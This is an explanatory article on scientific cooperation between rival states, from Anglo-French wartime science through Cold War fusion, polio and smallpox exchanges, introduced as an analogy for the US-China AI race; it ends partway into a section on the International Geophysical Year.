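# Scientific cooperation between rival states, and its use as an analogy for the AI race

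## What does it mean for rival states to share science, and how old is the practice?

Scientific cooperation between rival states means that results, specimens, people or honours pass between countries whose governments are at war or arming against each other. British and French naturalists cooperated through the wars of the eighteenth century, and American and Soviet scientists did so under the threat of nuclear attack. Much of this cooperation rests on scientific internationalism, the view that scientific knowledge belongs to everyone and should cross borders even between enemies. People who argue about competition in artificial intelligence (AI), mostly between the United States and China, now cite these episodes to support opposite conclusions.

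A government that fears a rival has good reasons to hide its scientists' findings, which the rival may use to build weapons or an industry that pays for them. But there are also good reasons to exchange findings. The rival's scientists know things that the government's own do not, some measurements need observers on both sides of a border, and without contact, officials have to guess at what the rival can do.

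Scholars of international relations describe part of the difficulty as a problem of relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Suppose two countries swap data, which saves one of them three years of work and the other five. Both are better off, but the first has lost two years against its rival. Few ministers would care about that loss in astronomy, but in missile guidance it could outweigh the three years saved.

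Officials often cannot tell the two situations apart in advance, because much research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead. Knowledge also spreads without any decision to share it. A spillover is a benefit from research that reaches people or countries that did not pay for it, as when a country forecasts its storms using another country's satellites, which can happen even if the two governments do not talk to each other.

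### Five kinds of exchange

Debates about sharing science with a rival run together at least five practices, and these differ in who has to agree to them.

An academy can honour a rival country's scientist on its own, with a medal or a foreign membership. This gives away no secrets, since the work is usually already published. The scientist may still need a government's permission to travel to accept the honour.

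Scientists can also choose to publish openly, unless the state employs them or a secrecy law covers their subject. AI companies face a newer form of this choice with frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. A company can make a frontier model open-weight, which means that anyone may download and run its trained parameters (the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's answers). This publishes the model to every country at once, and the company cannot take it back.

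Exchanging visits or data falls in between. Scientists can normally write to each other and send unrestricted data without permission, but travellers need a visa, or a safe-conduct in wartime, and some equipment needs an export licence. Security officials tend to worry more about visits than about papers, because visitors pick up skills and impressions that are never published.

A joint project, such as a shared experiment or spacecraft, needs governments at nearly every step to provide money, issue customs papers and set rules on who may see what.

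Only governments can bind themselves to limit a danger, for instance by banning a type of weapons test. Scientists can prepare such an agreement through track-two dialogue, which means unofficial talks between scientists or former officials of rival states. A government may also start with a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as a hotline or advance notice of a launch, which lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. None of these steps requires the states to exchange science, and a great deal of scientific exchange can take place without them. Awarding a medal to an enemy scientist in wartime is therefore weak evidence that the two governments could agree on arms.

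### The dates of three rivalries

The Cold War, the armed rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, lasted from about 1947 until the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Historians usually date the space race, their contest in spaceflight, from the mid-1950s to 1975. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 and the first human in orbit, Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961. The United States landed two men on the Moon in July 1969. In July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit.

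The phrase "AI race" describes AI development as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one side can win. The race has no agreed starting date. In July 2017, China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022, the United States restricted the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and the following month the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI chatbots into mass use. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model close to the best American ones at the time. Researchers in the two countries continued to read each other's papers throughout this period.

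### British and French science in wartime

Admirers of scientific internationalism like to cite cases from Britain and France. Their slogan comes from Edward Jenner, the English physician who in 1798 published his finding that cowpox inoculation gives immunity to smallpox, and who wrote in a letter that the sciences were never at war. Gavin de Beer, an embryologist who directed the Natural History Museum in London in the 1950s, used the line as a title. *The sciences were never at war* (De Beer, 1960) prints letters that British and French scientists exchanged while their countries fought.

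De Beer counted about sixty years of war between Britain and France from the 1660s, when both countries founded their scientific academies, to the fall of Napoleon. He argued that their scientists never stopped communicating during that period. He had served in both world wars, and modern conditions looked to him like barbarism by comparison. Shipitsyna (2024), in *Науки меж собой никогда не воевали*, a Russian article titled after Jenner's line, sees the anxieties of the early Cold War in his introduction. Because the surviving letters come from correspondences that worked, his book is also open to a selection effect, in which people remember and cite successes and leave out failures.

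Jenner asked for favours as well as stating principles. His papers at Duke University include requests for the return of a relative whom France held as a prisoner of war. Samples of his vaccine went round the world while vaccination was still new in England, according to *The Sciences were Never at War* (2014), the Royal Society of Tasmania's notice of a historian's lecture on how vaccination came to Napoleonic France. The vaccine had some military value because it protected recruits as well as children, but no minister could have withdrawn the method once Jenner had published it.

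### Franklin's letter for Captain Cook

Benjamin Franklin had acted on the same idea twenty years before Jenner published. On 10 March 1779, during the American War of Independence, he wrote to the captains of all American armed ships as Congress's envoy to the French court. The British navigator James Cook had left England in 1776 on his third voyage of exploration and was due home. Franklin's *Letter respecting Captain Cook* said that if Cook's ship fell into the captains' hands, they should not treat it as an enemy, plunder it or delay its return, but should help its crew "as common friends to mankind". He argued that better geography makes it easier for distant nations to exchange useful products and skills, and that it helps other sciences grow.

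Franklin's wording shows how little authority his request carried. He "recommends" rather than orders. He assures the captains that Congress and "your own American owners" will approve, which suggests that he had asked neither. The owners mattered because many of these ships were privateers, private vessels that made their money from captured ships and cargo, and Franklin was asking their captains to let a prize go.

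France gave its own navy a similar instruction. According to an early account quoted in Images of Old Hawaii's *Revolutionary War*, the French measure was the work of the statesman Turgot, but the idea probably came first from Franklin. Cook's biographer Andrew Kippis later claimed that Congress had overruled Franklin and told its ships to seize Cook, but he withdrew the story as false in 1795. The British government was grateful to Franklin, and the Admiralty sent him the three-volume printed account of the voyage with the king's approval. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, sent him a gold medal.

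No American captain had to choose between following Franklin's letter and taking the prize money, because Cook's ships met neither French nor American vessels on the way home. Cook himself had died in Hawaii on 14 February 1779, a little over three weeks before Franklin wrote. The episode is good evidence of what a diplomat thought it right to offer, but it does little to show what a privateer would have done.

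### Banks and the captured plants

The French instruction to protect Cook later helped a French scientist. Joseph Banks, a botanist who had sailed with Cook, was president of the Royal Society from 1778 to 1820. In 1796 he heard from Jacques-Julien de Labillardière, a French botanist who had lost the plants he collected on an expedition to Australian waters. The British navy had captured the ships carrying them, and the exiled brother of Louis XVI had ordered the collection presented to Queen Charlotte. Banks persuaded the Queen to give it up. He told Labillardière that the sciences of two nations could be at peace while their politics were at war, and that the British had taken this as an axiom ever since the French had protected Cook.

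Banks gave up an advantage here, because he had never published his own Australian plants and Labillardière's would have helped him do so. Labillardière published 265 engravings between 1804 and 1806, in what Shipitsyna calls the first large-scale description of the Australian flora.

But Banks made a different argument to a British minister, saying that returning the collection would add to the glory of the English national character. Lipkowitz (2013), in *Seized natural-history collections and the redefinition of scientific cosmopolitanism*, compares the case with that of the Dutch ruler's natural-history cabinet, which French commissioners carried off in 1795. The French justified keeping it by saying that conquest had freed a private collection from isolation and opened it to the public. She finds no common rule in how the two countries treated such booty, and she sees in both a new scientific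 nationalism "that purported to be cosmopolitan". This is a serious correction to de Beer. Both sides did speak of a science above nations, but they also used that language to flatter themselves.

The same language served similar purposes a century later, during the First World War. *The Philosopher and the Rooster* (Somsen, 2020) traces how academics used internationalist arguments in propaganda and diplomacy. The rhetoric outlasted even the exclusion of German scientists from international meetings after the war.

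Banks needed his government for nearly everything he did. A British law of May 1793 banned sending strategic goods, food, clothing and much else to France. It did not mention journals, but its purpose could easily cover them. In March 1797 Banks asked the prime minister, William Pitt, for an interview and for permission to send the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* to Paris. The next day, without waiting for the interview, he sent several volumes through a Frenchman who had come to England to negotiate over prisoners. Much also depended on go-betweens. Distillations' *The Blockade Runner* (2015) calls the chemist Charles Blagden, one of the first Britons to reach Paris in the short peace of 1802, the Royal Society's "informal scientific ambassador".

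Banks could do less when a person was at stake rather than a parcel. The Neapolitans captured the geologist Déodat de Dolomieu on his way back from Napoleon's Egyptian expedition and imprisoned him in March 1799. Banks wrote to the British ambassador in Naples and to the ambassador's wife, a favourite of the queen there. His efforts made prison more bearable for Dolomieu, who wrote a geological treatise there, but Dolomieu was released only in 1801, after a peace treaty and in exchange for a British officer. The French thanked Banks by electing him to their National Institute, which had replaced the old academies. His critics in London used his letter of thanks to accuse him of lacking patriotism.

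### Davy in Paris

Humphry Davy met the same suspicion. Davy, a chemist at the Royal Institution in London, had used electric current to break up substances that nobody had decomposed before, and in 1807 the French Institute awarded him a prize that Napoleon had founded. He did not hear of it from the French for some time. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *New Light Shed on French Wartime Honour for British Chemist* (2008) describes a letter of March 1808 in which a French naval officer explained that he could not get the news through the British blockade. Some British newspapers objected to Davy's accepting the prize. According to his friend Thomas Poole, Davy replied that if two governments are at war, their men of science are not.

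In 1813 Davy wanted to cross France to study extinct volcanoes in Auvergne and a live one at Naples. Napoleon had refused passports to several British noblemen. *The Life of Sir Humphry Davy, Bart. LL.D*, an 1831 biography by John Ayrton Paris, relates that he consented immediately and unconditionally when the Institute pointed out what Davy's discoveries might reveal about volcanoes. Davy left London on 13 October with his wife, her maid and his young assistant, Michael Faraday. Officials at the Breton port of Morlaix arrested the party when it landed, because the only English people then in France were prisoners and the passports looked forged. Word from the capital took six or seven days to arrive.

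The French chemists received him warmly. On 2 November he sat to the right of the Institute's president. At a Philomatic Society dinner eleven days later, the diners drank to the Royal Society of London but chose not to toast the emperor, out of consideration for their guest. Most of them held government posts, and some worried afterwards about what Napoleon might do.

Then Davy began to compete with his hosts. On 23 November the physicist André-Marie Ampère gave him a sample of iodine, a then unidentified substance that a Paris saltpetre manufacturer had found by accident. French chemists had been puzzling over it for more than a year. Davy studied it in his hotel room with portable apparatus. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, who had only just received a sample, told the Institute on 6 December that it resembled chlorine and might be either an element or a compound of oxygen. Davy gave a general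 account of its chemical nature in a letter of 11 December, followed by a long paper for the Royal Society. Gay-Lussac and his colleague Louis Jacques Thénard were furious with Ampère for giving Davy the sample, and in 1830 an English resident of Paris reported that both were still bitter towards Davy. Other French chemists thought he had acted honestly. Davy's biographer doubts that anyone would have identified iodine by the end of 1814 without the visit. If he is right, everyone learned more because Davy came, although the French chemists lost credit they had expected to receive.

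British opinion took the journey as a political act. The radical journalist Leigh Hunt published an essay on it in his weekly *The Examiner* on 24 October, before Davy had even reached Paris. Eighteen years later, Davy's biographer still felt a need to defend him. He insists that Davy, "so far from truckling to French politics", walked out of a play that slandered a British general, and reports Lady Davy's statement that her husband objected to attending the court of his country's bitterest enemy. By this account, Davy never met Napoleon.

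### Flinders on Mauritius

Matthew Flinders also carried a French passport, which Banks had helped him get, when he sailed in 1801 to chart the coasts of Australia. The passport described his ship, the *Investigator*, but the ship proved rotten, and Flinders set out for home as a passenger on another vessel. That vessel struck a reef, and he continued in a leaking schooner, the *Cumberland*. In December 1803 he stopped for repairs at Mauritius, then the French colony of Île de France, and learned there that Britain and France were at war again.

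The governor, General Charles Decaen, wanted to know why Flinders had arrived in the *Cumberland* with a passport for the *Investigator*. "You are imposing on me, sir!" he said, according to *Captivity*, a chapter of a Flinders biography. Flinders's answer, in his own account at the State Library of New South Wales, was that the passport "was intended to protect the voyage" and described the ship only to prevent fraud. That is the better reading of what such a document was for. Decaen locked him up as an impostor and a spy. According to the History Trust of South Australia, Flinders spent three months in seclusion, then moved to a garden prison and later to a planter's house, and was not freed until June 1810.

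Scientists on the island behaved much as de Beer would have hoped. In an introduction to Flinders's years there, Breelle describes fruitful exchanges with the local learned society and with French naval officers, alongside a tense relationship with the governor. These exchanges did not get Flinders released. When he reached England at the end of 1810, according to a document in the Flinders papers at Royal Museums Greenwich, he found that the French had published his discoveries as the work of their own explorer, Nicolas Baudin, and had renamed every point and port.

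### Rank, favour and military value

Rank and connections largely explain why Davy was held at Morlaix for a week and Flinders on Mauritius for six and a half years. Davy had the emperor's permission, and Paris was close enough to confirm it. Mauritius was months away by sea, and although Napoleon's government approved Flinders's release in 1806, Decaen kept holding him. Nobody in these cases had a right that a court would enforce. Even Davy's guide in Paris, an Englishman named Underwood, was formally a detainee, and he was at liberty there through the Empress Josephine's favour.

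Few people benefited from this kind of favour, and it could end. By the summer of 1806 Banks had secured the release of ten English scholars from French captivity. He then quarrelled with the head of the British Admiralty over freeing a French naval captain, Pierre-Bernard Milius, and gave up the work.

It also helped that pressed plants and a violet vapour threatened nobody. Governments considered the subject of the research but did not look very carefully at what else the scientist knew. In July 1813, three months before he sailed, Davy was arguing with a friend's firm about the label on its gunpowder, which it made by a process based on his experiments. London still let him leave and Napoleon let him in. His biographer, who covers both the gunpowder dispute and the journey in one chapter, records no objection from either side on this ground.

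Sea charts were harder to treat as harmless, because a war fleet could use the same chart as a merchant ship. According to the database AustLit's summary of an article on the spying charge, lofty French and British talk about neutral voyages sometimes concealed a demand for military intelligence. Decaen read the passport ungenerously, but his worry was not absurd. A professional surveyor living on an island for years would almost certainly notice its harbours and defences, and British forces took Mauritius in December 1810, six months after Decaen released Flinders.

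## What did American, British and Soviet scientists exchange on Earth during the Cold War?

Banks and Davy had relied on favours from people in power, but Cold War governments negotiated scientific visits in advance, by number and category, much as they negotiated trade. William Lacy, President Eisenhower's special assistant for East-West exchanges, and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, signed the main American-Soviet agreement on 27 January 1958. The Lacy-Zarubin agreement covered students, scientists, films, orchestras and exhibitions. It was an executive agreement rather than a treaty, so it did not need the Senate's approval. The two sides renegotiated it every two years, and later every three, until the Soviet Union dissolved.

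The agreement made visits reciprocal, so each government let in roughly as many people as it sent. The quota was 20 graduate students each way in the first academic year and 30 in the next. The two national academies of sciences and the two atomic energy agencies added their own agreements in 1959. Each host could turn down a nominee, but if Washington refused a Soviet engineer, Moscow could refuse an American historian in return. Negotiators also spent months of 1958 deciding how many films each side would exchange. Moscow wanted a one-for-one exchange, although Hollywood made about 400 features a year and Soviet studios fewer than 100. They settled on ten American films for seven Soviet ones.

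The two countries exchanged equal numbers of visitors but gained different kinds of knowledge. The Soviet government mostly sent scientists and engineers, because it wanted American technical skill. The American students mostly specialised in Russian history and literature, and Washington wanted to learn about a country on which it had little information. Both governments got what they wanted, but American critics rightly complained that what the Soviet visitors learned had more military use. Science and technology remained the most disputed part of the programme.

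The agreement also gave Soviet agencies the signed text they needed to plan their budgets. It protected officials who received Americans, because they could point to it if anyone questioned them. Scientists in fusion and polio research had started their exchanges two years earlier without that protection.

### Fusion research under secrecy

In nuclear fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the Sun and in a hydrogen bomb. To get usable power from fusion, physicists have to heat a thin gas to many millions of degrees, which turns it into a plasma, a mixture of free electrons and nuclei. Touching a solid wall would ruin the plasma, so they try to hold it in place with magnetic fields.

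The Soviet programme for controlled fusion was originally meant to make material for nuclear weapons. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) dates the programme to a resolution that Stalin approved in May 1951, after Argentina's president had wrongly claimed that a physicist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. Andrei Sakharov calculated that a reactor he had designed with Igor Tamm could produce up to 100 grams of tritium a day, or 80 times as much uranium-233. Even in top secret reports, the physicists wrote "goo" for plasma, "altitude" for temperature and "jet" for magnetic field. One prominent theoretician lost his job in 1952 because he knew somebody who had emigrated.

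Britain was secretive about fusion research too. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) describes a meeting at which officials and scientists resolved to hide the likelihood that electrical discharges in gas could lead to fusion. George Thomson, a Nobel laureate at Imperial College London, agreed to withdraw a paper he had already submitted for publication. Two of his researchers left the project because they did not want to do classified work. The secrecy did little to stop other countries from having the same ideas, since physicists in Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had each begun building magnetic devices independently.

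### Kurchatov at Harwell

Igor Kurchatov, who had run the Soviet nuclear programme since 1943, broke this silence in Britain. In April 1956 he arrived at Portsmouth on a Soviet cruiser with the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the premier, Nikolai Bulganin. On 26 April he lectured at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and he had brought printed copies of the lecture in Russian and English. *The possibility of producing thermonuclear reactions in a gaseous discharge* (Kurchatov, 1956) is the published text.

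About 300 Harwell physicists heard him, according to *60 years ago*, an article by ITER, the international fusion project that later grew out of these contacts. He showed them equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs of discharges, and admitted that several observations still had no explanation. None of it was new to his audience, who had been doing much the same experiments, but their government still forbade them to tell him so.

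Kurchatov had the support of his political leaders, but he also had a scientific reason to talk. Soviet experiments were stuck at temperatures below about 30 electronvolts, or roughly 350,000 degrees, and Shafranov, who worked in the programme, remembers the period as one of profound pessimism. Kurchatov was sharing a problem he could not solve, which was easier than sharing a solution. He also withheld some work. His lecture dealt with pinches, devices in which a strong current creates a magnetic field that squeezes the plasma, while Sakharov's and Tamm's reports on a magnetic reactor stayed classified until 1958.

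Western officials were slow to answer. Some, especially in Washington, suspected a trick to draw state secrets out of naive physicists. On 2 May, an MP asked in the House of Commons whether Britain would now release equivalent information, according to Hansard (1956), the record of parliamentary debates. Two weeks later, R. A. Butler answered a similar question for the government, saying that the lecture did "not necessitate any special acceleration" of declassification (Hansard, 1956).

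For the next two years, physicists discussed their research without saying what it was for. At a conference in Venice in June 1957, British, American and Soviet researchers presented papers on ionised gases and could tell from the contents who else was doing the same work. In January 1958 Harwell announced that its machine ZETA had produced a plasma of 300 electronvolts. Shafranov and a colleague had to guess the machine's design from newspaper reports. They guessed wrong, but their calculations helped with the design of a new Soviet machine, the T-3. Harwell's announcement also proved to be wrong, and Western physicists still remembered the error ten years later.

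The United States and Britain fully declassified their magnetic fusion research programmes on 30 August 1958, just before a United Nations conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union published four volumes of its own reports. One Soviet paper described an unnamed ring-shaped machine that, according to ITER's *Which was the first "tokamak"*, was effectively a tokamak.

The most admired design at Geneva was the American stellarator, invented by Lyman Spitzer of Princeton, in which external coils produce the whole confining field. It impressed Kurchatov so much that he urged his colleagues to drop the half-built T-3 and make a stellarator instead. Shafranov and a colleague argued for keeping the T-3, and the project continued. Openness had led everyone to favour copying the same design, and the Soviet Union nearly abandoned its best machine as a result.

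### Why nobody believed the T-3

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that holds plasma, with external coils that create a strong magnetic field along the ring. An electric current through the plasma heats it and creates a second field around it. In August 1968, at a conference near Novosibirsk in Siberia, Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, announced that electrons in his tokamaks had exceeded 10 million degrees. He had held the plasma for 10 to 20 milliseconds. According to ITER's *August 1968*, the Princeton stellarator had never exceeded one million degrees or one millisecond.

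Many of the physicists present did not believe Artsimovich's claim to have confined plasma thirty times longer than predicted by a formula named after the physicist David Bohm. Under this formula, hotter plasma escapes faster. Plasma in earlier ring-shaped machines had leaked away at about the rate the formula gave, and some physicists had come to treat it as a law of nature.

Melvin Gottlieb, director of Princeton's plasma physics laboratory, objected more specifically that the high temperature readings might come from "runaway" electrons. An electric field in a plasma can accelerate a small number of electrons far beyond the rest, and an instrument that responds strongly to them will show a high temperature even if most of the plasma is cool. Gottlieb told Artsimovich to put a wire into the plasma, which would stop the runaways and make the measured temperature drop.

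The Soviet group had checked its temperature figures, but only with its own instruments. Tuck and Lubkin's *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*, an account of his American visit in 1969, gives the temperatures for the nuclei, which were cooler than the electrons. Measurements of atoms escaping from the plasma gave 4.5 million degrees, and a count of neutrons from fusion reactions gave 5 million, each with an error of 10 per cent. Some physicists thought the escaping-atom measurement was too high. Artsimovich had himself dismissed other laboratories' fusion claims, so he knew that a group's own word carried little weight.

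Artsimovich therefore invited his rivals to measure the plasma themselves. Culham, the British fusion laboratory, had used laser light to measure the temperature of the plasma in ZETA. According to *Derek Robinson* (Connor and Windsor, 2011), a memoir of one of the physicists who went, Artsimovich first made the proposal to Culham's director, Sebastian Pease, in 1967, and the decision to go ahead was made at the Novosibirsk conference. The Soviet group needed confirmation of its results, and the British could try their method on an exceptionally interesting plasma.

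### How scattered light gives a temperature

The method is called Thomson scattering, after George Thomson's father, J. J. Thomson. A laser sends a short pulse of single-wavelength light into the plasma. The light makes the electrons oscillate, and each electron scatters a tiny part of it in other directions. If the electron is moving, the Doppler effect changes the wavelength of the scattered light, as it changes the pitch of a passing siren.

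In a plasma, electrons move in all directions at many different speeds, so the scattered light comes out spread over a range of wavelengths. Plotted as brightness against wavelength, it forms a bell curve. Hotter electrons move faster and produce a wider curve. For speeds well below that of light, the width is roughly

Δλ = 2λ sin(θ/2) √(2kT/mc²)

Here λ is the laser's wavelength, θ the angle through which the light scatters, T the electron temperature, m the electron's mass, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Δλ is the distance from the middle of the curve to the point where the brightness has dropped to 37 per cent of its peak. For a ruby laser's red light, at 694 nanometres, and a detector at right angles to the beam, Δλ is about 19 nanometres for a plasma at 100 electronvolts and about 61 nanometres at 1,000 electronvolts (about 11.6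 million degrees). The total brightness of the scattered light gives the electron density, according to Energy Encyclopedia.

This answered Gottlieb's objection, because a few runaway electrons would add only a faint fringe far from the middle of the curve, and its main body would still show the temperature of the ordinary electrons. The method also measures one chosen spot at a time, so a team can scan across the plasma. Its weakness is that such a thin gas scatters very little light.

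### A British team in Moscow

Derek Robinson, aged 27, went to Moscow first, for 13 months, under an exchange agreement between Culham and the Kurchatov Institute. His employer, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), required that a "reliable person" accompany him, and his wife, whom he had married in March 1968, filled that role. The Robinsons arrived that October, six weeks after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. They could not travel more than 50 kilometres from Moscow without permission, and the authorities turned down even Artsimovich's requests on their behalf. When a doctor at the British embassy suspected a stomach ulcer and advised Robinson to go home, he refused because leaving would have endangered the project.

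The rest of the team brought about five tonnes of equipment in the spring of 1969. They needed top-level clearance, according to UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow*. They had to open the T-3's ring to fit windows, so their hosts let foreigners take apart the machine whose results were in question. In ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, the physicist Mike Forrest recalls that most things in the institute looked crude, but the occasional sophisticated instrument made the visitors think of military work. Apparently nobody showed them where those instruments came from.

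At first the measurement failed because the laser's 30-joule pulse was long and the glow of impurities in the plasma drowned out the scattered light. The team's fallback was a fast optical switch that released 3 joules in 20 to 30 billionths of a second. The detector then collected light for only about a hundred-thousandth as long, so it picked up far less of the glow, and the signal rose to about ten times the noise. But the more intense beam made bubbles in a quartz prism. Robinson, whose British colleagues had gone home for a time, solved these problems with the Soviet physicists and saw a signal in early July.

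By 6 August the team had 88 results. Connor and Windsor give temperatures above 1,000 electronvolts, and densities 50 per cent higher than the Soviet microwave instruments had indicated. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), the team's paper in *Nature* that November, gives a range from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts and reports agreement with other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible. A Soviet physicist, Volodya Sannikov, co-wrote the paper. The results showed that Artsimovich had been right, and the team had no reason to flatter him.

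### What the measurement changed

Princeton physicists converted their largest stellarator into a tokamak, and within six months it matched the Soviet T-3. Other tokamaks began operating in Britain in 1971 and in Japan and France in 1973, according to Energy Encyclopedia. Jassby (2008), in *Stellarator pro and con*, calls the end of Princeton's stellarator work and the American turn to tokamaks arguably the most important episodes in the US magnetic fusion programme.

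The British laser measurements probably get too much credit for the American move to tokamaks. Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969) appeared in July, before the British team had finished, and names five American laboratories that were already proposing tokamaks. They were reacting to lectures Artsimovich had just given during a month in the United States, although he had recommended waiting a year or two until his interpretation was certain. The laser results settled an argument between laboratories and their funders, and Princeton, which had the most to lose, could no longer hold out against tokamaks.

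The Soviet Union gained less from these exchanges than its rivals did. It won recognition, but better-funded foreign laboratories quickly caught up. In 1978 a Princeton tokamak heated nuclei to about 8,000 electronvolts. The Soviet government does not seem to have minded much, probably because nobody was close to building a fusion power station and by then neither side needed a magnetic fusion machine for its bombs. The American government did keep much of its laser fusion research secret until the 1990s, because in laser fusion powerful beams compress a pellet of fuel in a way that resembles the inside of a hydrogen bomb.

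The Soviet authorities continued to control physicists after releasing their research. Mikhail Ioffe of the Kurchatov Institute was awarded the Ford Prize at American physicists' request, but he had to refuse it on instructions "from above". According to Shafranov et al., this soured his relations with foreign colleagues. Officials also hid Sakharov's part in inventing the tokamak, at first because he designed weapons and after 1968 because he had become a dissident, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov is tokamak's originator*.

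Work that began with the T-3 led to the largest joint experiment in fusion, ITER, a giant tokamak now under construction in southern France. By the 1980s the big tokamaks had revealed problems that, according to Wikipedia's *Tokamak*, could be solved only with a machine too expensive for any single country. The project grew out of an agreement to cooperate on fusion that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made at their Geneva summit in November 1985. The United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. China joined the same year, and in 2006 seven members signed the agreement to build ITER: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Russia remained a member after invading Ukraine in 2022. But the project has been very slow. In 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034, almost half a century after the summit.

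### Sabin, Chumakov and the polio vaccine

The polio exchange was more urgent because children were falling ill. The virus can paralyse or kill, and large epidemics reached the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Hektoen International (2020) gives a Soviet incidence of 8.7 cases per 100,000 people in 1955 and 9.4 in 1957. The government set up a polio institute in Moscow under the virologist Mikhail Chumakov.

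American doctors already had Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, an injection of killed virus that the United States had begun using widely in 1955. Albert Sabin, a virologist in Cincinnati, was working on a rival vaccine made of live but weakened virus. People could swallow it, which made it cheap and easy to give to millions, and it protected the gut, where the virus multiplies. However, the weakened virus might regain its strength as it passed from child to child. Sabin had tested his vaccine on thirty adult volunteers in an Ohio prison in the winter of 1954-55, but that was too few people to reveal a rare harm. As Salk's vaccine spread, Sabin also began to run out of unprotected American children for a large trial.

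Chumakov and other Soviet virologists came to the United States in early 1956, mainly to study Salk's vaccine. According to Distillations, the American government let them travel between laboratories only by train, for "security" reasons. Chumakov got on very well with Sabin and invited him to the Soviet Union. Sabin went about five months later, after the FBI had interrogated him twice.

Scientists, specimens and vials of vaccine then crossed the border in both directions for about a decade. According to *Polio Vaccination across the Iron Curtain*, the FBI and the State Department approved, although the Department of Defense warned that the materials and research could help make biological weapons. The dual-use risk was real, because growing a virus in bulk requires similar skills whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon. The civilian agencies evidently thought the vaccine was worth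 that risk.

On the Soviet side, Chumakov had to argue with scientists who doubted that a mass trial was necessary or safe, and with officials of the Russian republic's health ministry. His institute learned to make the vaccine from Sabin's strains. *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (Chumakov, Voroshilova and colleagues, 1961) reports that about 15.2 million people were vaccinated in 1959 and more than 77.4 million, over a third of the Soviet population, in the next stage in 1960. After the 1959 campaign, the polio rate fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level, depending on the region.

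American scientists were sceptical of these results, as they had been of the T-3 at first, and again an outsider investigated. The World Health Organization (WHO) sent Dorothy Horstmann, a virologist at Yale, whose report endorsed the Soviet findings. In *The Sabin live poliovirus vaccination trials in the USSR, 1959*, Horstmann (1991) recalls the early doubts and WHO's support for large trials, and writes that her report contributed to American acceptance of the vaccine.

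Horstmann's check was weaker than the one in Moscow ten years later. Robinson's team repeated the measurement with its own instrument, but Horstmann could not repeat a campaign among millions of children, so she had to judge Soviet laboratories and records. The mass campaign also had no placebo group to show how far polio would have declined without the vaccine. Its size made up for some of this, because a vaccine that often caused paralysis would have been hard to overlook among 15 million people. A rare harm could still escape notice. The weakened virus does very occasionally cause polio, which is why the United States went back to an injected vaccine in 2000.

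Each side gained something it could not easily have got alone. The Soviet Union received a cheap vaccine without having to develop it, and Sabin received a far larger trial than he could have held at home. Other countries also benefited, including Hungary, which already had Salk's vaccine and got Sabin's from the Soviet Union.

### Smallpox

In June 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to WHO's yearly assembly in Minneapolis that its members eradicate smallpox everywhere. The Soviet Union had recently returned to WHO after walking out in 1949. Zhdanov quoted a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner, who developed the smallpox vaccine, that future nations would know the disease only from history. Zhdanov also had a practical motive, because the Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home but cases kept arriving from neighbouring countries.

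The assembly adopted the goal in 1959 but gave it very little money. The American government was focused on a campaign against malaria. In the mid-1960s it began to support smallpox and measles vaccination in West and Central Africa, and in 1966 the assembly narrowly approved a proper budget. Donald Henderson, an American doctor, took charge of the intensified programme. He later recalled that WHO's director-general expected it to fail and wanted an American to take the blame.

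The Soviet Union gave the smallpox eradication campaign more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives in hot countries without refrigeration. The United States gave money and many of the field epidemiologists, and an American company supplied a forked needle that let each vial vaccinate about four times as many people. Most of the vaccinators came from the affected countries, which also paid most of the cost. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

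While Henderson and his colleagues worked to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was preparing it as a weapon. His colleagues in the field had no means of knowing this. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that Soviet specialists brought a virulent strain home from India in 1967, and that weapons scientists later chose it for production. This account of the strain's origin rests largely on his word. If it is true, a public health mission supplied the strain for a weapon that eradication then made more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating.

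### The International Geophysical Year

Geophysicists had a stronger reason to cooperate than most scientists, since nobody can study the Earth's magnetic field or its weather from one country. During the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, researchers from 67 countries made coordinated measurements of the oceans, the ice, the upper atmosphere and much else. They chose the period because the Sun would be at its most active. Lloyd Berkner, an American physicist, had suggested the idea at a dinner in 1950. The Soviet Union joined after Stalin's death.

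The organisers set up World Data Center A in the United States, B in the Soviet Union and C in several other countries, mainly in Western Europe. Each was supposed to hold a full set of the results, so that access would not depend on one government's goodwill and the data would survive if a centre burned down or closed. China withdrew shortly before the start because the organisers had admitted Taiwan.

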